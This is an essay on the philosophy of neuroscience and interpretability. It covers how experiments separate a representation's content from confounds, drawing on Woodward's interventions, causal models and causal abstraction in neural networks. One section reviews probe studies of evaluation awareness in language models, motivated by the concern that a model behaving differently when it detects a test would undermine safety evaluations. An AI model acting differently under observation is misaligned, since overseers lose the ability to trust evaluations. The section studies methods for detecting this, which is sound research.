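Pohl and colleagues offer a clearer way to describe what such experiments measure. They call the feature of interest s, the other features n and the neural response r. H stands for entropy, the amount of uncertainty about something, which is one bit for a fair coin. I stands for mutual information, and a vertical bar means "given". They define three measures, each running from 0 to 1:

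- **Sensitivity** is I(s; r) / H(s), the share of the variation in the feature that one could recover from the response.
- **Specificity** is I(s; r) / H(r), the share of the variation in the response that the feature explains.
- **Invariance** to n is 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s). It is high if, once s is fixed, the other features explain little of what still varies in the response.

A group of cells that responds to both orientation and contrast could have high sensitivity to orientation, because one can recover the angle from its activity, but low specificity, because contrast causes much of the variation in that activity. Pohl and colleagues also measure sensitivity with the other features held fixed, as I(s; r | n) / H(s | n).

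The running example is a search for a neural response that represents the ripeness of apples. A participant looks at apples and decides whether to eat each one while researchers record brain activity. Unknown to the researchers, the response follows colour. Suppose that it occurs for every red apple and no green one, and that of 100 apples, 50 are ripe and 50 are red. The result depends on how many apples are either ripe and red or unripe and green.

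| Apples whose colour matches their ripeness | Sensitivity to ripeness | Invariance to colour | Sensitivity to ripeness with colour held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 1 | Undefined | Undefined |
| 80 of 100 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, every ripe apple is red, so the response gets a perfect score for predicting ripeness, even though ripeness is the wrong feature. Invariance to colour is undefined because the response never varies among ripe apples or among unripe ones, so the formula divides zero by zero.

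In the second row, 40 of the 50 red apples are ripe. Someone who knows the response is still uncertain about ripeness, by

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits,

so it has removed 0.28 of the original one bit. Among the ripe apples, 40 produce the response and 10 do not, and colour explains the whole difference, which is why invariance to colour is 0. In the third row, colour and ripeness are independent, and the response carries no information about ripeness at all.

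The response is a perfect guide to colour, but if the researchers had not recorded colour, they could have mistaken its score of 0.28 in the second row for a sign that it represents ripeness poorly. Pohl and colleagues point out that representations are often inaccurate, so nobody should expect perfect sensitivity. The last column separates the two possibilities. A response that followed ripeness alone would score 1 there in the second and third rows, but this one scores 0. Even the 20 mismatched apples are enough to show this, if their colour is recorded.

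### What the experimenter has to assume

To run the crossed version of this experiment, the researchers need to treat both ripeness and colour as candidates for what the response represents, and be able to tell ripe apples from unripe ones and red apples from green ones. They do not need to assume that the response represents ripeness. Even if they hoped it did, the experiment would still have shown that they were wrong.

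This counts against the second premise of the charge, that selecting a feature is justified only if the vehicle is about that feature. The researchers varied colour hoping that the response would not depend on it, much as Lettvin and colleagues did when they dimmed their lamp. They chose colour because they suspected that the response was about ripeness, but the results could still have counted against that hypothesis.

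Research on number provides a real example of the same problem. Many neuroscientists hold that part of the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, represents how many things an animal sees. Collections with more items usually take up more space, so researchers design displays of dots in which number, dot size and spacing vary as independently as possible. Pohl and colleagues report mixed results. Some studies found that the response to number stays the same when low-level visual features change, or when people hear the items instead of seeing them. But one study found that the number an area responds to most strongly depends on the size of the items, and another found that activity in overlapping areas depends on both number and the physical size of a printed numeral. The area may therefore represent a mixture of number and size, at least when the task does not require attention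 to number.

There is better evidence that place cells, which fire when a rat is in a particular location, respond to location itself. They need some visual cues, but they still respond to location when any single cue is removed or when smells and sounds change. Any of these changes could have shown that the cells were responding to something else.

These designs conflict with Eliasmith's advice to use natural frequencies. If ripe apples in nature are nearly always red, a natural sample is a bad way to find out whether a response follows ripeness or colour. Pohl and colleagues note that researchers often choose unnatural stimuli to separate features that usually occur together. Natural frequencies are more useful for finding out how reliably a response indicates a feature in the animal's ordinary life. However, a relationship found with artificial stimuli in the laboratory may not hold elsewhere.

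### What the list leaves out

Crossing ripeness with colour shows that the response does not follow ripeness, but not that it follows colour. If the red apples were also darker than the green ones and nobody varied brightness, the evidence would support "red" no better than it previously supported "ripe". Researchers can vary brightness too, but they will still leave out some other feature. Pohl and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can mislead whenever the analysis omits a relevant feature.

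Some methods rely less on a list of named candidates. Researchers can present many random patterns of light and dark and reconstruct a neuron's receptive field from its responses. As *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor models for visual receptive fields* explains, this works if the neuron is linear, meaning roughly that its response is a weighted sum of the brightness at each point. For other neurons, researchers have trained deep networks to predict the responses and used them to generate tailored stimuli. Such methods can find a pattern that nobody thought to test. But researchers still choose to search among patterns of light, so they would not discover that a response depended on an apple's smell. Someone also has to describe the pattern the search finds.

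The list of features affects the analysis as well as the choice of stimuli. *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, by Hacohen and Vishne, discusses an experiment in which Mante and colleagues (2013) showed monkeys a cloud of moving red and green dots. A cue told the monkey whether to judge the main direction of movement or the main colour. The team recorded more than 1,000 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, and most of them responded to a mixture of features. But across the population, one combination of firing rates varied with motion and another, largely independent one varied with colour. Researchers who group the trials by motion see an orderly response to motion, but they have to group the same trials by colour to see the response to colour.

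Hacohen and Vishne give a simple illustration of how this can happen. Suppose two neurons fire at rates

n₁ = ½X + ½Y and n₂ = ½X − ½Y,

where X and Y are two features of the world. Neither rate by itself is enough to work out X or Y. But n₁ + n₂ gives X exactly, and n₁ − n₂ gives Y.

They conclude that a single vehicle, the whole population, has two contents, and that the researchers' explanatory interests help determine both. One could instead treat the sum and the difference as two vehicles with one content each. Hacohen and Vishne resist this division because both combinations use the same neurons. But two combinations can vary independently even when they share all their neurons, so this reason does not seem decisive. Either way, the researchers' interests do not create the relationship with colour, because grouping the trials by colour would have shown no orderly pattern if the population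 had not tracked it.

A harder problem arises when no stimulus could separate two features. In a display of dots,

total area = number of dots × average area of a dot.

An experimenter who adds dots to a display can hold either their average area or their total area fixed, but not both. Using several displays, the experimenter can still distinguish a response to number from a response to average area or to total area. But the experimenter cannot use any display to distinguish a response to number from a response to total area divided by average area, because these two quantities are always equal.

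Quine's example in *Word and Object* (1960) has this form. A linguist hears people say "gavagai" when a rabbit appears. As Eliasmith summarises the argument, even if a rabbit always prompted the word, this would not show whether the speakers see the animal as a rabbit or as undetached rabbit parts. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are undetached rabbit parts, and vice versa. The linguist is in the same position as the researchers in the first row of the apple table, but has no equivalent of a ripe green apple to look for.

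The linguist might point to a rabbit's ear and then to its foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai, since the two belong to one rabbit but are different parts. But to ask this, the linguist needs to know which expression means "the same". Quine argued that one could translate that expression differently, for instance as "part of the same animal as", and keep the rival interpretation.

Quine's problem is different from the disjunction problem. An experimenter can separate "dog" from "dog or fox" by showing a fox, but must then decide whether the response is a mistake. No such trial can separate "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit parts", because showing one always shows the other.

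The charge of circularity is partly right. A researcher who reports that a state represents rabbits rather than undetached rabbit parts has relied on something that no choice of stimuli could test, such as a preference for simple descriptions or for the way humans divide up the world. For most purposes this makes no difference, since both descriptions predict the same responses. A single neuron also probably lacks a content precise enough to make only one of them correct. The problem affects only descriptions that apply to exactly the same stimuli, so it gives no reason to think that an experimenter who varies colour and ripeness has assumed which one the response follows.

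### Contrasting prompts

Researchers who study language models vary features by writing or collecting different prompts. Some are investigating whether a model has an internal state that represents being tested, because a model that behaved differently during tests would make safety evaluations unreliable. They often run the model on one set of prompts that look like tests and another that look like ordinary use, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. They then treat the resulting direction in activation space as a candidate vehicle. Alternatively, they train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations which set a prompt belongs to.

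Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found a problem much like that of the ripe red apples. Standard test questions tend to have a rigid format, such as multiple choice, while real users write more freely, so a probe trained to tell the two apart could be responding to the format. Devbunova therefore varied format and context independently, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Another model rewrote real users' requests as test questions, which produced ordinary-use prompts in a test format. For informal test prompts, Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues from a conversational reasoning test. The table gives the share of each group that the probe classified as a test.

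| Prompts | Probe trained on the usual contrast | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Informal lines from a dialogue test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests as written | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests rewritten as test questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's output followed the format almost perfectly. Rewriting users' requests in a formal academic tone, without the test format, barely changed the probe's output, so it was not simply responding to formality. Devbunova had also matched prompt lengths in the usual contrast.

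Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the difference between testing and ordinary use, but the evidence for this is weaker. The prompts used to check it came from the same four groups as its training prompts. Both kinds of test prompt came from published test sets, while both kinds of user prompt came from a single collection of conversations, so the probe may have learned to recognise differences in subject matter between these sources. Neither probe classified any prompts from AdvBench or HarmBench, two safety test sets, as tests. A real user might also send these harmful requests, so the model may have had no way to tell that they were tests. Still, the result does not support the idea that the second probe had found a general representation of being tested.

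Some researchers try to remove such differences in advance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a direction built from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair set the same task and match in style, length and topic. They differ only in the wording that suggests either a test or ordinary use. The paper argues that this matching makes the direction unlikely to capture unrelated features.

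But the wording can matter a great deal. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways of presenting a task as a test and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use. Noël combined them into 36 contrasts with identical task text and used these to build directions in ten language models. Noël then compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Two directions built with the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, but when the wording differed, the cosine was about 0.37, an angle of roughly 68 degrees.

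The choice of wording also changed what a researcher would conclude about models. Noël scored how well each direction separated test prompts from ordinary ones in four sizes of Qwen2.5. Depending on the wording, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the variation in the scores. Adding more wordings would make the comparison between models considerably more reliable, but adding more tasks would barely help.

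Models may still have a representation of being tested, and Noël does not claim otherwise. About 27 per cent of the variation in the directions was common to all the wordings, which might reflect such a representation or something else the wordings shared. The result also does not refute the matched pairs in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. Some effects of wording will average out if the 16 pairs are worded in varied ways, but will remain if they all rely on the same few phrases.

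A tester and an ordinary user could send exactly the same text, so a model can respond to being tested only through some cue in the prompt. For any one cue, a researcher could say that the model represents the cue and not the test. Varying the cues weakens this explanation. Dretske similarly appealed to the changing retinal images of a single object to argue that an experience is about the object rather than the images. However, the researcher still has to think of the cues to vary.

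### How physicists corrected their thermometers

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes a similar problem in the history of physics. To measure temperature by the height of a liquid in a tube, we have to know how the height changes with temperature. But to find that out by experiment, we seem to need a thermometer that already works. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, which is measurement that relies on a law connecting what we observe to what we want to know.

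Thermometers that agreed at 0 and 100 degrees gave different readings in between, depending on the liquid inside. According to NYU lecture notes on the book, when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol thermometer reads 44 and the water thermometer reads 26. Nobody could look up the true temperature to settle which was right.

In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault approached the problem by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. If a type measures temperature correctly, two thermometers of that type should give the same reading in the same conditions, even if they differ in some detail of construction. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, and the experimenter can know this without knowing the temperature. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* reports that Regnault's favoured instrument, the air thermometer,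 proved more consistent than its rivals. This was not final proof, because he could always have varied another detail, and at some point he had to judge the agreement good enough to continue.

Chang tells a similar story about very high temperatures, which the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured by how much pieces of clay shrank in a kiln. His critics used other methods, and according to the NYU notes, each was as poorly established as Wedgwood's. Their main strength was that they agreed with each other. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast summarises it, researchers begin from an imperfect position and use their results to correct it.

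Research on representations can proceed in the same way. Hubel and Wiesel began with spots and replaced them when the cells responded better to an edge. Noël's experiment closely resembles Regnault's. If each of the 36 wordings is a good way to find a model's representation of being tested, the resulting directions should agree. They do not, so a researcher can reject the assumption that any of the wordings will work, without first knowing how, or whether, the model represents being tested.

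The comparison with thermometers is less helpful when the instruments agree. Physicists could provisionally treat temperature as whatever the most consistent thermometers measured, and revise this as their theories improved. A neuroscientist cannot treat ripeness as whatever a consistent group of neurons tracks, because fifty neurons could agree perfectly while all tracking the colour of apples. The experimenter can discover this only by including apples whose colour and ripeness do not match.

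Because thermometers have a purpose, as Fodor pointed out, people also have good reason to call a reading wrong when it disagrees with all the others. A neuron that responds differently from its neighbours may be wrong, or it may represent something else. Comparing responses can correct a researcher's assumption about what a neuron tracks, but it doesn't provide a standard for when the neuron itself is wrong. It also can't decide between "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit parts" in Quine's example, because both interpretations would fit every comparison equally well.

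## Deciding what counts as an intervention on a feature

A researcher who has decided to vary the ripeness of apples separately from their colour might try ripening them in a warm room, but this may also redden them, soften them and change their smell. If a participant's neural response then changes, the researcher can attribute that to ripeness only after ruling out these other changes as causes. Nobody can change one feature of an apple and nothing else, so the researcher needs a standard for deciding which accompanying changes matter.

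### Woodward's conditions

A change that the experimenter makes freely can still fail to count as an intervention. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, low air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm. An experimenter who sets the barometer's dial at random will find that it has no effect on storms. But if the experimenter checks the air pressure and sets the dial to match, the readings will still correlate with storms. A drug trial can go wrong in another way. Patients may recover because taking a drug raises their hopes, even if the drug itself does nothing.

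The philosopher James Woodward, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, set out conditions in 2003 that exclude both cases. Let X be the variable the experimenter wants to change, Y the variable that might respond, and I whatever the experimenter does. I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if:

1. I causes X.
2. I takes over from the usual causes of X, so that X depends on I alone.
3. I affects Y only through X, if it affects Y at all.
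4. I is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that acts by a route avoiding X.

The placebo effect violates the third condition, and the experimenter who checks the air pressure violates the fourth. Woodward then uses interventions to define causation. Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, and X is a direct cause if Y would change even with all the other variables under study held fixed.

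Woodward argues that defining causation in terms of interventions is not viciously circular, even though the definition of an intervention mentions causes. An experimenter needs to know how the intervention I is related to X, and whether I can affect Y by a route that bypasses X, but does not need to know whether X causes Y. For example, a researcher can find out how much a sugar pill helps patients without knowing whether the drug works. Woodward's definition also implies that a gardener's failure to water a plant can cause the plant's death. Theories that require a transfer of energy from cause to effect rule this out.

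In *Interdefining Causation and Intervention*, Baumgartner agrees that the definition is informative but argues that nobody could use it to discover a cause. To show that I causes X, we would have to show that some intervention on I changes X. We would then have to show that this second intervention causes I, which would require a third, and so on without end.

Baumgartner and Drouet, in *Identifying intervention variables*, give the example of testing whether depression causes insomnia by giving patients an antidepressant. The test is informative only if the drug has no direct effect on sleep, so someone has to study its side effects first. They accept that we recognise some interventions. If a coin toss decides which patients get a drug, everyone agrees that the toss controls the treatment and doesn't otherwise affect recovery. But they argue that this knowledge must draw on some understanding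 of causation beyond Woodward's definition, such as the idea that causes come before their effects and make them more probable. Gijsbers and de Bruin (2013), in *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity*, also think Woodward's theory makes it mysterious how anyone could begin to acquire causal knowledge. They look for the starting point in our experience of acting.

This is a serious objection to Woodward's definition as a complete account of how we learn about causes, but a much weaker objection to any particular experiment. Whatever justifies our confidence in coin tosses is not evidence about whether the drug works, so the trial's result can still contradict the researcher's hypothesis.

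However, scientists disagree about whether a manipulation changed only what it was meant to change. Baumgartner and Drouet cite the nineteenth-century dispute between Louis Pasteur and Félix Pouchet over whether life can arise spontaneously. Experimenters tried to remove every trace of life from air by heating it, passing it through sulphuric acid or filtering it through cotton. A believer in spontaneous generation could always object that the treatment had also destroyed some lifeless ingredient that life needs to arise.

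### Omar and Sofia

If a researcher can always raise such an objection, a causal hypothesis may become impossible to refute. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate this with an imaginary dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B. They are jointly normal, both with mean 0, and have variances of 1 and 2 and a covariance of 1. He is sure that no hidden factor affects both, but he does not know which causes the other. Writing N(m, v) for a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, two models fit his data equally well:

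- **A causes B:** A follows N(0, 1), and B equals A plus noise with variance 1.
- **B causes A:** B follows N(0, 2), and A equals half of B plus noise with variance ½.

The models make different predictions about what would happen if Omar set B to 5. A should still follow N(0, 1) if A causes B, but N(2.5, 0.5) if B causes A.

Sofia is sure that A causes B and tells Omar to test this by setting B to 5. On his first attempt B still varies, so they agree that he has not set it to 5. On his second attempt B is always 5, but A is always 1. Omar asks whether this means that A does not cause B. Sofia answers that he has changed A as well, and that he must change B without changing the distribution of A. On his third attempt B is always 5 and A follows N(0, 1), and Sofia says she was right.

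Her prediction that A would keep its distribution could not have failed, because she refused to count any action as setting B alone unless A kept it. Someone who believed that B causes A could defend that model in the same way, as the table shows.

| Result, with B always 5 | Verdict if one believes A causes B | Verdict if one believes B causes A |
|---|---|---|
| A is always 1 | Omar changed both | Omar changed both |
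| A follows N(0, 1) | Omar changed only B, and the prediction was right | Omar changed both |
| A follows N(2.5, 0.5) | Omar changed both | Omar changed only B, and the prediction was right |

### Why the circle is hard to avoid

Jørgensen and colleagues trace the problem to two uses of the word "intervention". It can mean an action in the world, such as giving a patient a pill, or an operation on a mathematical model that replaces the rule for one or more variables and leaves the other rules unchanged. They reserve the word for the second use and define an interpretation as a rule that specifies which intervention on the model, if any, each action counts as.

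Let P(a) be the distribution that researchers observe after action a, and P(d) the distribution that the model predicts for intervention d. The model is valid under an interpretation if P(a) = P(d) whenever a counts as d.

Sofia takes her interpretation from the model itself. An action counts as an intervention if it gives the target variables their intended distributions, leaves every other variable depending on its causes as the model describes, and creates no dependence that the model rules out. These three conditions all hold exactly when P(a) = P(d), so an action counts as an intervention only if the model predicted its result correctly. As a corollary, every model that fits the observational data passes every intervention test. Jørgensen and colleagues call this interpretation circular.

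A better interpretation might seem easy to find. They list four requirements that a reasonable one would seem to meet:

- **D1:** If an action has the result that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- **D2:** An action cannot count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- **D3:** Whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
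- **D4:** An action that creates a dependence the model rules out does not count as an intervention.

They then prove that any interpretation that meets all four must agree with the circular one about every action that changes the observed distribution. Suppose action a counts as intervention d. By D4, the result of a contains no dependence that the model rules out. We can therefore construct an intervention b, perhaps one that alters every variable, for which the model predicts exactly this result. If we add b to the interventions under consideration, a counts as b by D1 and still counts as d by D3. By D2, the model must then predict the same result for b and d. So any action that counts as d must have the result the model predicts for d.

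For example, Omar's second attempt refutes Sofia's model only if the result "A is 1 and B is 5" counts as setting only B to 5. But the model also has an intervention that sets A to 1 and B to 5, and its prediction for that intervention exactly matches the result. D1 makes the action count as that intervention, and D2 then prevents it from counting as setting only B.

### One way out and its cost

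A researcher who wants a test that can fail has to give up at least one of the four requirements. Jørgensen and colleagues consider giving up D1 by allowing only perfect interventions, which make a variable independent of its causes in the model. A variable that still varies with its causes then counts as not intervened on, so nobody can defend a model by claiming that an action partly altered how such a variable works.

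They apply this rule to cholesterol. Suppose two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, vary independently and both follow N(0, 1), and a score for heart disease is

score = 2 × LDL − HDL + noise.

A researcher who measures only total cholesterol will find that the score is, on average, ½ higher for each extra unit. A model in which the total causes heart disease therefore predicts that raising the total by 1 will raise the score by ½. But a treatment that raises LDL by 1 will raise the score by 2, and one that raises HDL by 1 will lower it by 1.

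In both cases the score still varies with the total, so under the perfect-intervention rule each treatment counts as changing only the total, and each refutes the model. Under the circular interpretation neither treatment counts, because the relation between the total and the score also changes. A treatment that raised LDL and HDL by ½ each would count, and it would have exactly the predicted effect. The paper *well defined interventions and causal variable choice* argues that total cholesterol is itself unsuitable as a cause in such a study because "raising it" is ambiguous.

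The rule can also settle the dispute between Omar and Sofia if Omar raises the mean of A by 1 instead of setting B to 5. Setting B to 5 would not settle it, because A cannot vary with a constant B, so someone who believes that B causes A can still say that Omar changed both. Suppose that A does cause B. When Omar raises the mean of A by 1, the mean of B also rises by 1, and the two go on varying together. Anyone who believes that B causes A must now count this as a change to B alone, which should have raised the mean of A by only ½.

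However, the rule can lead researchers to reject a model for the wrong reason. An action might fix one variable and slightly alter how another depends on its causes. Under the rule, this counts as an intervention on the first variable alone, so the side effect is counted as an error in the model. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this can happen even to a model whose interventions could reproduce the result of every available action. They point out that such actions may be difficult to rule out.

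Another option is to count only the simplest way of bringing about a change. If volunteers in a study of smoking also take up vigorous exercise, they have not taken up smoking in the simplest way, so their results do not count. But this requires a measure of simplicity, and it would be circular to count how many of the model's variables an action changes. The choice of measure can also determine whether the model's prediction is right. In one of the paper's examples, two of the three places on the left have a reward, and the model predicts that going left leads to a reward two times in three. If the simplest way to go left is to pick a place at random, the prediction is right. If it is to walk to the nearest place, which has no reward, the prediction is wrong.

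According to Jørgensen and colleagues, scientists usually rely on protocols, background knowledge and conventions to decide which actions count as interventions, often without stating them. An experiment can refute a model only relative to those assumptions.

### What causal abstraction inherits

In causal abstraction, an action counts as changing a variable in the simpler model if it counts as one of the matching interventions in the detailed model. In an appendix, Jørgensen and colleagues ask how to decide whether an action counts as one of those interventions. If we decide by using a still more detailed model, the same question arises for that model. This regress resembles the one Baumgartner found in Woodward's theory.

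They regard artificial neural networks as an exception. Engineers build a network as a causal model with known connections, so the meaning of setting a neuron's activation to 0.7 seems unambiguous. Even the circular interpretation is harmless at the level of neurons, because we already have good reason to regard one model of them as correct.

But this certainty about neurons does not automatically extend to the simpler model. In an example from the same appendix, a variable has four equally likely values, and a simpler model describes it with two binary digits. The simpler model treats the digits as independent, so if we set the second digit to 0, the first should be 0 only half the time. Yet setting the original variable to its first value makes both digits 0. If that counts as setting the second digit, the simpler model is wrong, although it meets a standard definition of an abstraction.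 In a network, the alignment map determines which changes to the neurons count as changing a variable of the simpler model.

The exception does not cover a network's input either. People can agree on which words a prompt contains and still disagree about whether editing those words changed only how much the prompt looks like a test.

### Checking the manipulation independently

Sofia's reasoning can protect a claim about content as easily as a claim about causes. Suppose a researcher believes that a neural state represents ripeness. When ripe green apples do not produce the state, the researcher decides that they were not ripe in the relevant way, but counts ripe red apples as successful changes in ripeness because they do produce it. By this standard, the state will respond to every change in ripeness, so no experiment can refute the label "ripeness", even if the state follows colour. Someone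 studying a language model would make the same mistake by deciding that a new wording makes a prompt look like a test only if it moves the activations along the supposed "being tested" direction.

To prevent this, the researcher needs to check the manipulation without relying on the state. With apples, the researcher could measure firmness and sugar content and decide which apples count as ripe before looking at any recordings. Measuring colour as well would show whether the treatment had changed it in some way unrelated to ripening, and presenting the apples in random order would help satisfy Woodward's fourth condition. The sugar meter may be inaccurate, but its errors do not depend on how the brain responds, so the hypothesis can still fail.

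The researcher might reasonably object that participants could not see that the green apples were ripe. The researcher can check this independently too, by asking the participants to sort green apples into ripe and unripe. If they can, and the state still does not differ between ripe and unripe green apples, the objection fails. If they cannot, the green apples were not a fair test, and the researcher would have had to disregard them even if the state had responded.

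A clean intervention on ripeness does not show that the state represents ripeness. Suppose ripening makes the apples red, and redness produces the state. Ripeness is then a cause of the state, and Woodward's third condition allows this because it excludes only effects that bypass ripeness. The crossed experiment with apples tests for this by holding colour fixed, which is also how Woodward's definition distinguishes a direct cause from one that acts through another variable.

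### From causes to content

Woodward's conditions concern causes and probabilities, not what anything represents, and they apply to barometers as well as brains. If Baumgartner and Drouet are right, experimenters need some causal knowledge that did not come from interventions, but this does not imply that they need to know what a neural state represents.

Circularity about causation can still lead to circularity about content. A researcher might hypothesize that the state responds to ripeness because it represents ripeness, and then use this hypothesis to decide which apples count as riper. If the state doesn't respond to a change in an apple, the researcher will conclude that the change didn't affect ripeness. The result then can't count against the claim that the state responds to ripeness, or against the claim that it represents ripeness.

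A researcher's belief about what a state represents can also influence what they hold fixed. One researcher might keep colour constant because it is a rival explanation, while another lets it vary because it is part of how ripeness looks. The second researcher's reasoning is circular if their only reason for letting colour vary is that the state represents ripeness, since that is what the experiment is meant to show. It isn't circular if the reason comes from knowledge of how apples ripen, although the experiment still cannot separate ripeness from colour.

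Some features cannot be changed on their own. Baumgartner discusses mental properties, which many philosophers think cannot change without a change in the brain. If the brain state counts as a separate cause of a person's behaviour, no change to the mental property can satisfy Woodward's conditions, so the mental property causes nothing. Ripeness raises a similar difficulty, since nobody can ripen an apple without altering its chemistry or texture. A researcher can treat these changes as part of ripening instead of as separate causes, and can justify this with facts about fruit. But ripeness may then turn out to be like total cholesterol. If the state responds more strongly to softer apples and less strongly to sweeter-smelling ones, it has no single response to ripeness, and the researcher should test softness and smell separately.

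## Changing internal states and matching them to an algorithm

Varying ripeness and colour can show which of them a neural response tracks, but not what the rest of the brain does with the response. To find that out, a researcher has to change the response itself. Artificial networks suit this kind of intervention because a researcher can record and overwrite any activation exactly. Interpreting the results is harder. One approach is to compare the network with an algorithm it might be following and check whether matching changes to both have matching effects.

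### A causal model of a simple task

In 1983 the psychologist David Premack introduced a task in which a subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs match. They match if the objects are the same within both pairs or different within both pairs. Two diamonds match two smiling faces, but not a smiling face and a frowning one. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard's *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, humans and chimpanzees succeed at the task, but pigeons and other primates have not.

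An obvious algorithm is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results. We can write it as a causal model, which consists of variables and a rule for each variable that gives its value in terms of others. Here every variable is either 0 or 1:

- **A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄** are the inputs, one for each object.
- **B₁** is 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise.
- **B₂** is 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise.
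- **C** is the output. It is 1 ("match") if B₁ = B₂, and 0 ("no match") otherwise.

Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a fixed value. If we set B₂ to 1, it stays at 1 whatever A₃ and A₄ are. An interchange intervention takes the fixed value from a run on a different input, called the source. The input being processed is called the base. For the base (1, 1, 1, 0), B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0, so the output is "no match". In any source where A₃ = A₄, B₂ is 1. Copying that value into the base run changes the output to "match".

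### The same intervention on a network

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small hand-built network that performs this task. It has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, and four units in its first layer. ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

When x₁ and x₂ are equal, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. When they differ, exactly one of these units is positive. The sum h₁ + h₂ is therefore |x₁ − x₂|, which we can call a. Similarly, h₃ + h₄ is |x₃ − x₄|, or b. The second layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The output unit adds the first two of these, which gives |a − b|, and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

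y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

An output of 0 counts as "match" and a positive output as "no match".

| First pair | Second pair | a | b | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | Match |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | No match |
| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | No match |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | 0 | Match |

The last two weights have to be negative. If the network added 0.99(a + b), two pairs that both differ would wrongly give 1.98. With inputs of 0 and 1, the network could do without these terms, since |a − b| alone gives the right answers. They matter in the fuller version that *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes, where arbitrary numbers stand for shapes and two pairs can differ by different amounts.

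Suppose we pair B₁ with the units h₁ and h₂, and B₂ with h₃ and h₄. For the base (1, 1, 1, 0), a is 0 and b is 1, so y is 0.01 and the answer is "no match". In a source where x₃ = x₄, both h₃ and h₄ are 0. If we copy those two activations into the base run, b and y become 0 and the answer changes to "match", as the algorithm predicts. With 16 possible bases and 16 possible sources, there are 256 such swaps for the second pair, and the network gives the same answer as the algorithm on all of them.

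Taking the values from a real input is important. Suppose we instead set both h₃ and h₄ to 5. They are equal, so we would read B₂ as 1, and the algorithm would predict "match" for the same base. But b would be 10 and y would be 0.1, which means "no match". This mismatch is poor evidence against the algorithm, because no input ever puts the network in that state.

### Causal abstraction

The comparison has a general form. Let L be the detailed system, here the network, and H the algorithm. The function τ translates a state of L into a state of H, and ω translates an intervention on L into an intervention on H. Writing Run(Lᵢ) for the state L reaches after intervention i, H is a causal abstraction of L if

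τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i under consideration. We can change the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the change and run the algorithm. Both routes must lead to the same place. In the example, i copies h₃ and h₄ from the source, ω(i) sets B₂ to 1, and both routes end at "match". Trained networks rarely meet this condition perfectly, so researchers usually report the interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the two outputs agree.

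*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes causal abstraction as a formal account of what it means for a vector inside a network to carry a concept. That sounds like a claim about content, so it matters how the internal states are interpreted. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give a rule for interpreting them without guessing what they represent. The investigator decides which units go with each variable and how to read the inputs, then runs the network and the algorithm on the same inputs. This pairs each state of the units with a value of the corresponding variable. The state h₃ = h₄ = 0 goes with B₂ = 1 only because it occurs when x₃ = x₄.

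A reading made this way can still be wrong. Suppose we claim that h₁ and h₂ stand for the identity of the first object. Both units are 0 whether the first pair is (1, 1) or (0, 0), so the same state would have to stand for both 1 and 0, and the claim fails before any intervention. Or suppose the network had an extra unit that was active whenever x₃ = x₄ but had no connection to the output. We could read B₂ from it without contradiction, but swapping its value would never change the network's answer, whereas changing B₂ in the algorithm would change the algorithm's answer.

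### Distributed alignment search

In a trained network, a variable often has no neurons to itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show why this matters with a network that checks whether two inputs are both 1. It has two hidden units,

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The proposed algorithm stores the first input in one variable and the second in another, then checks both.

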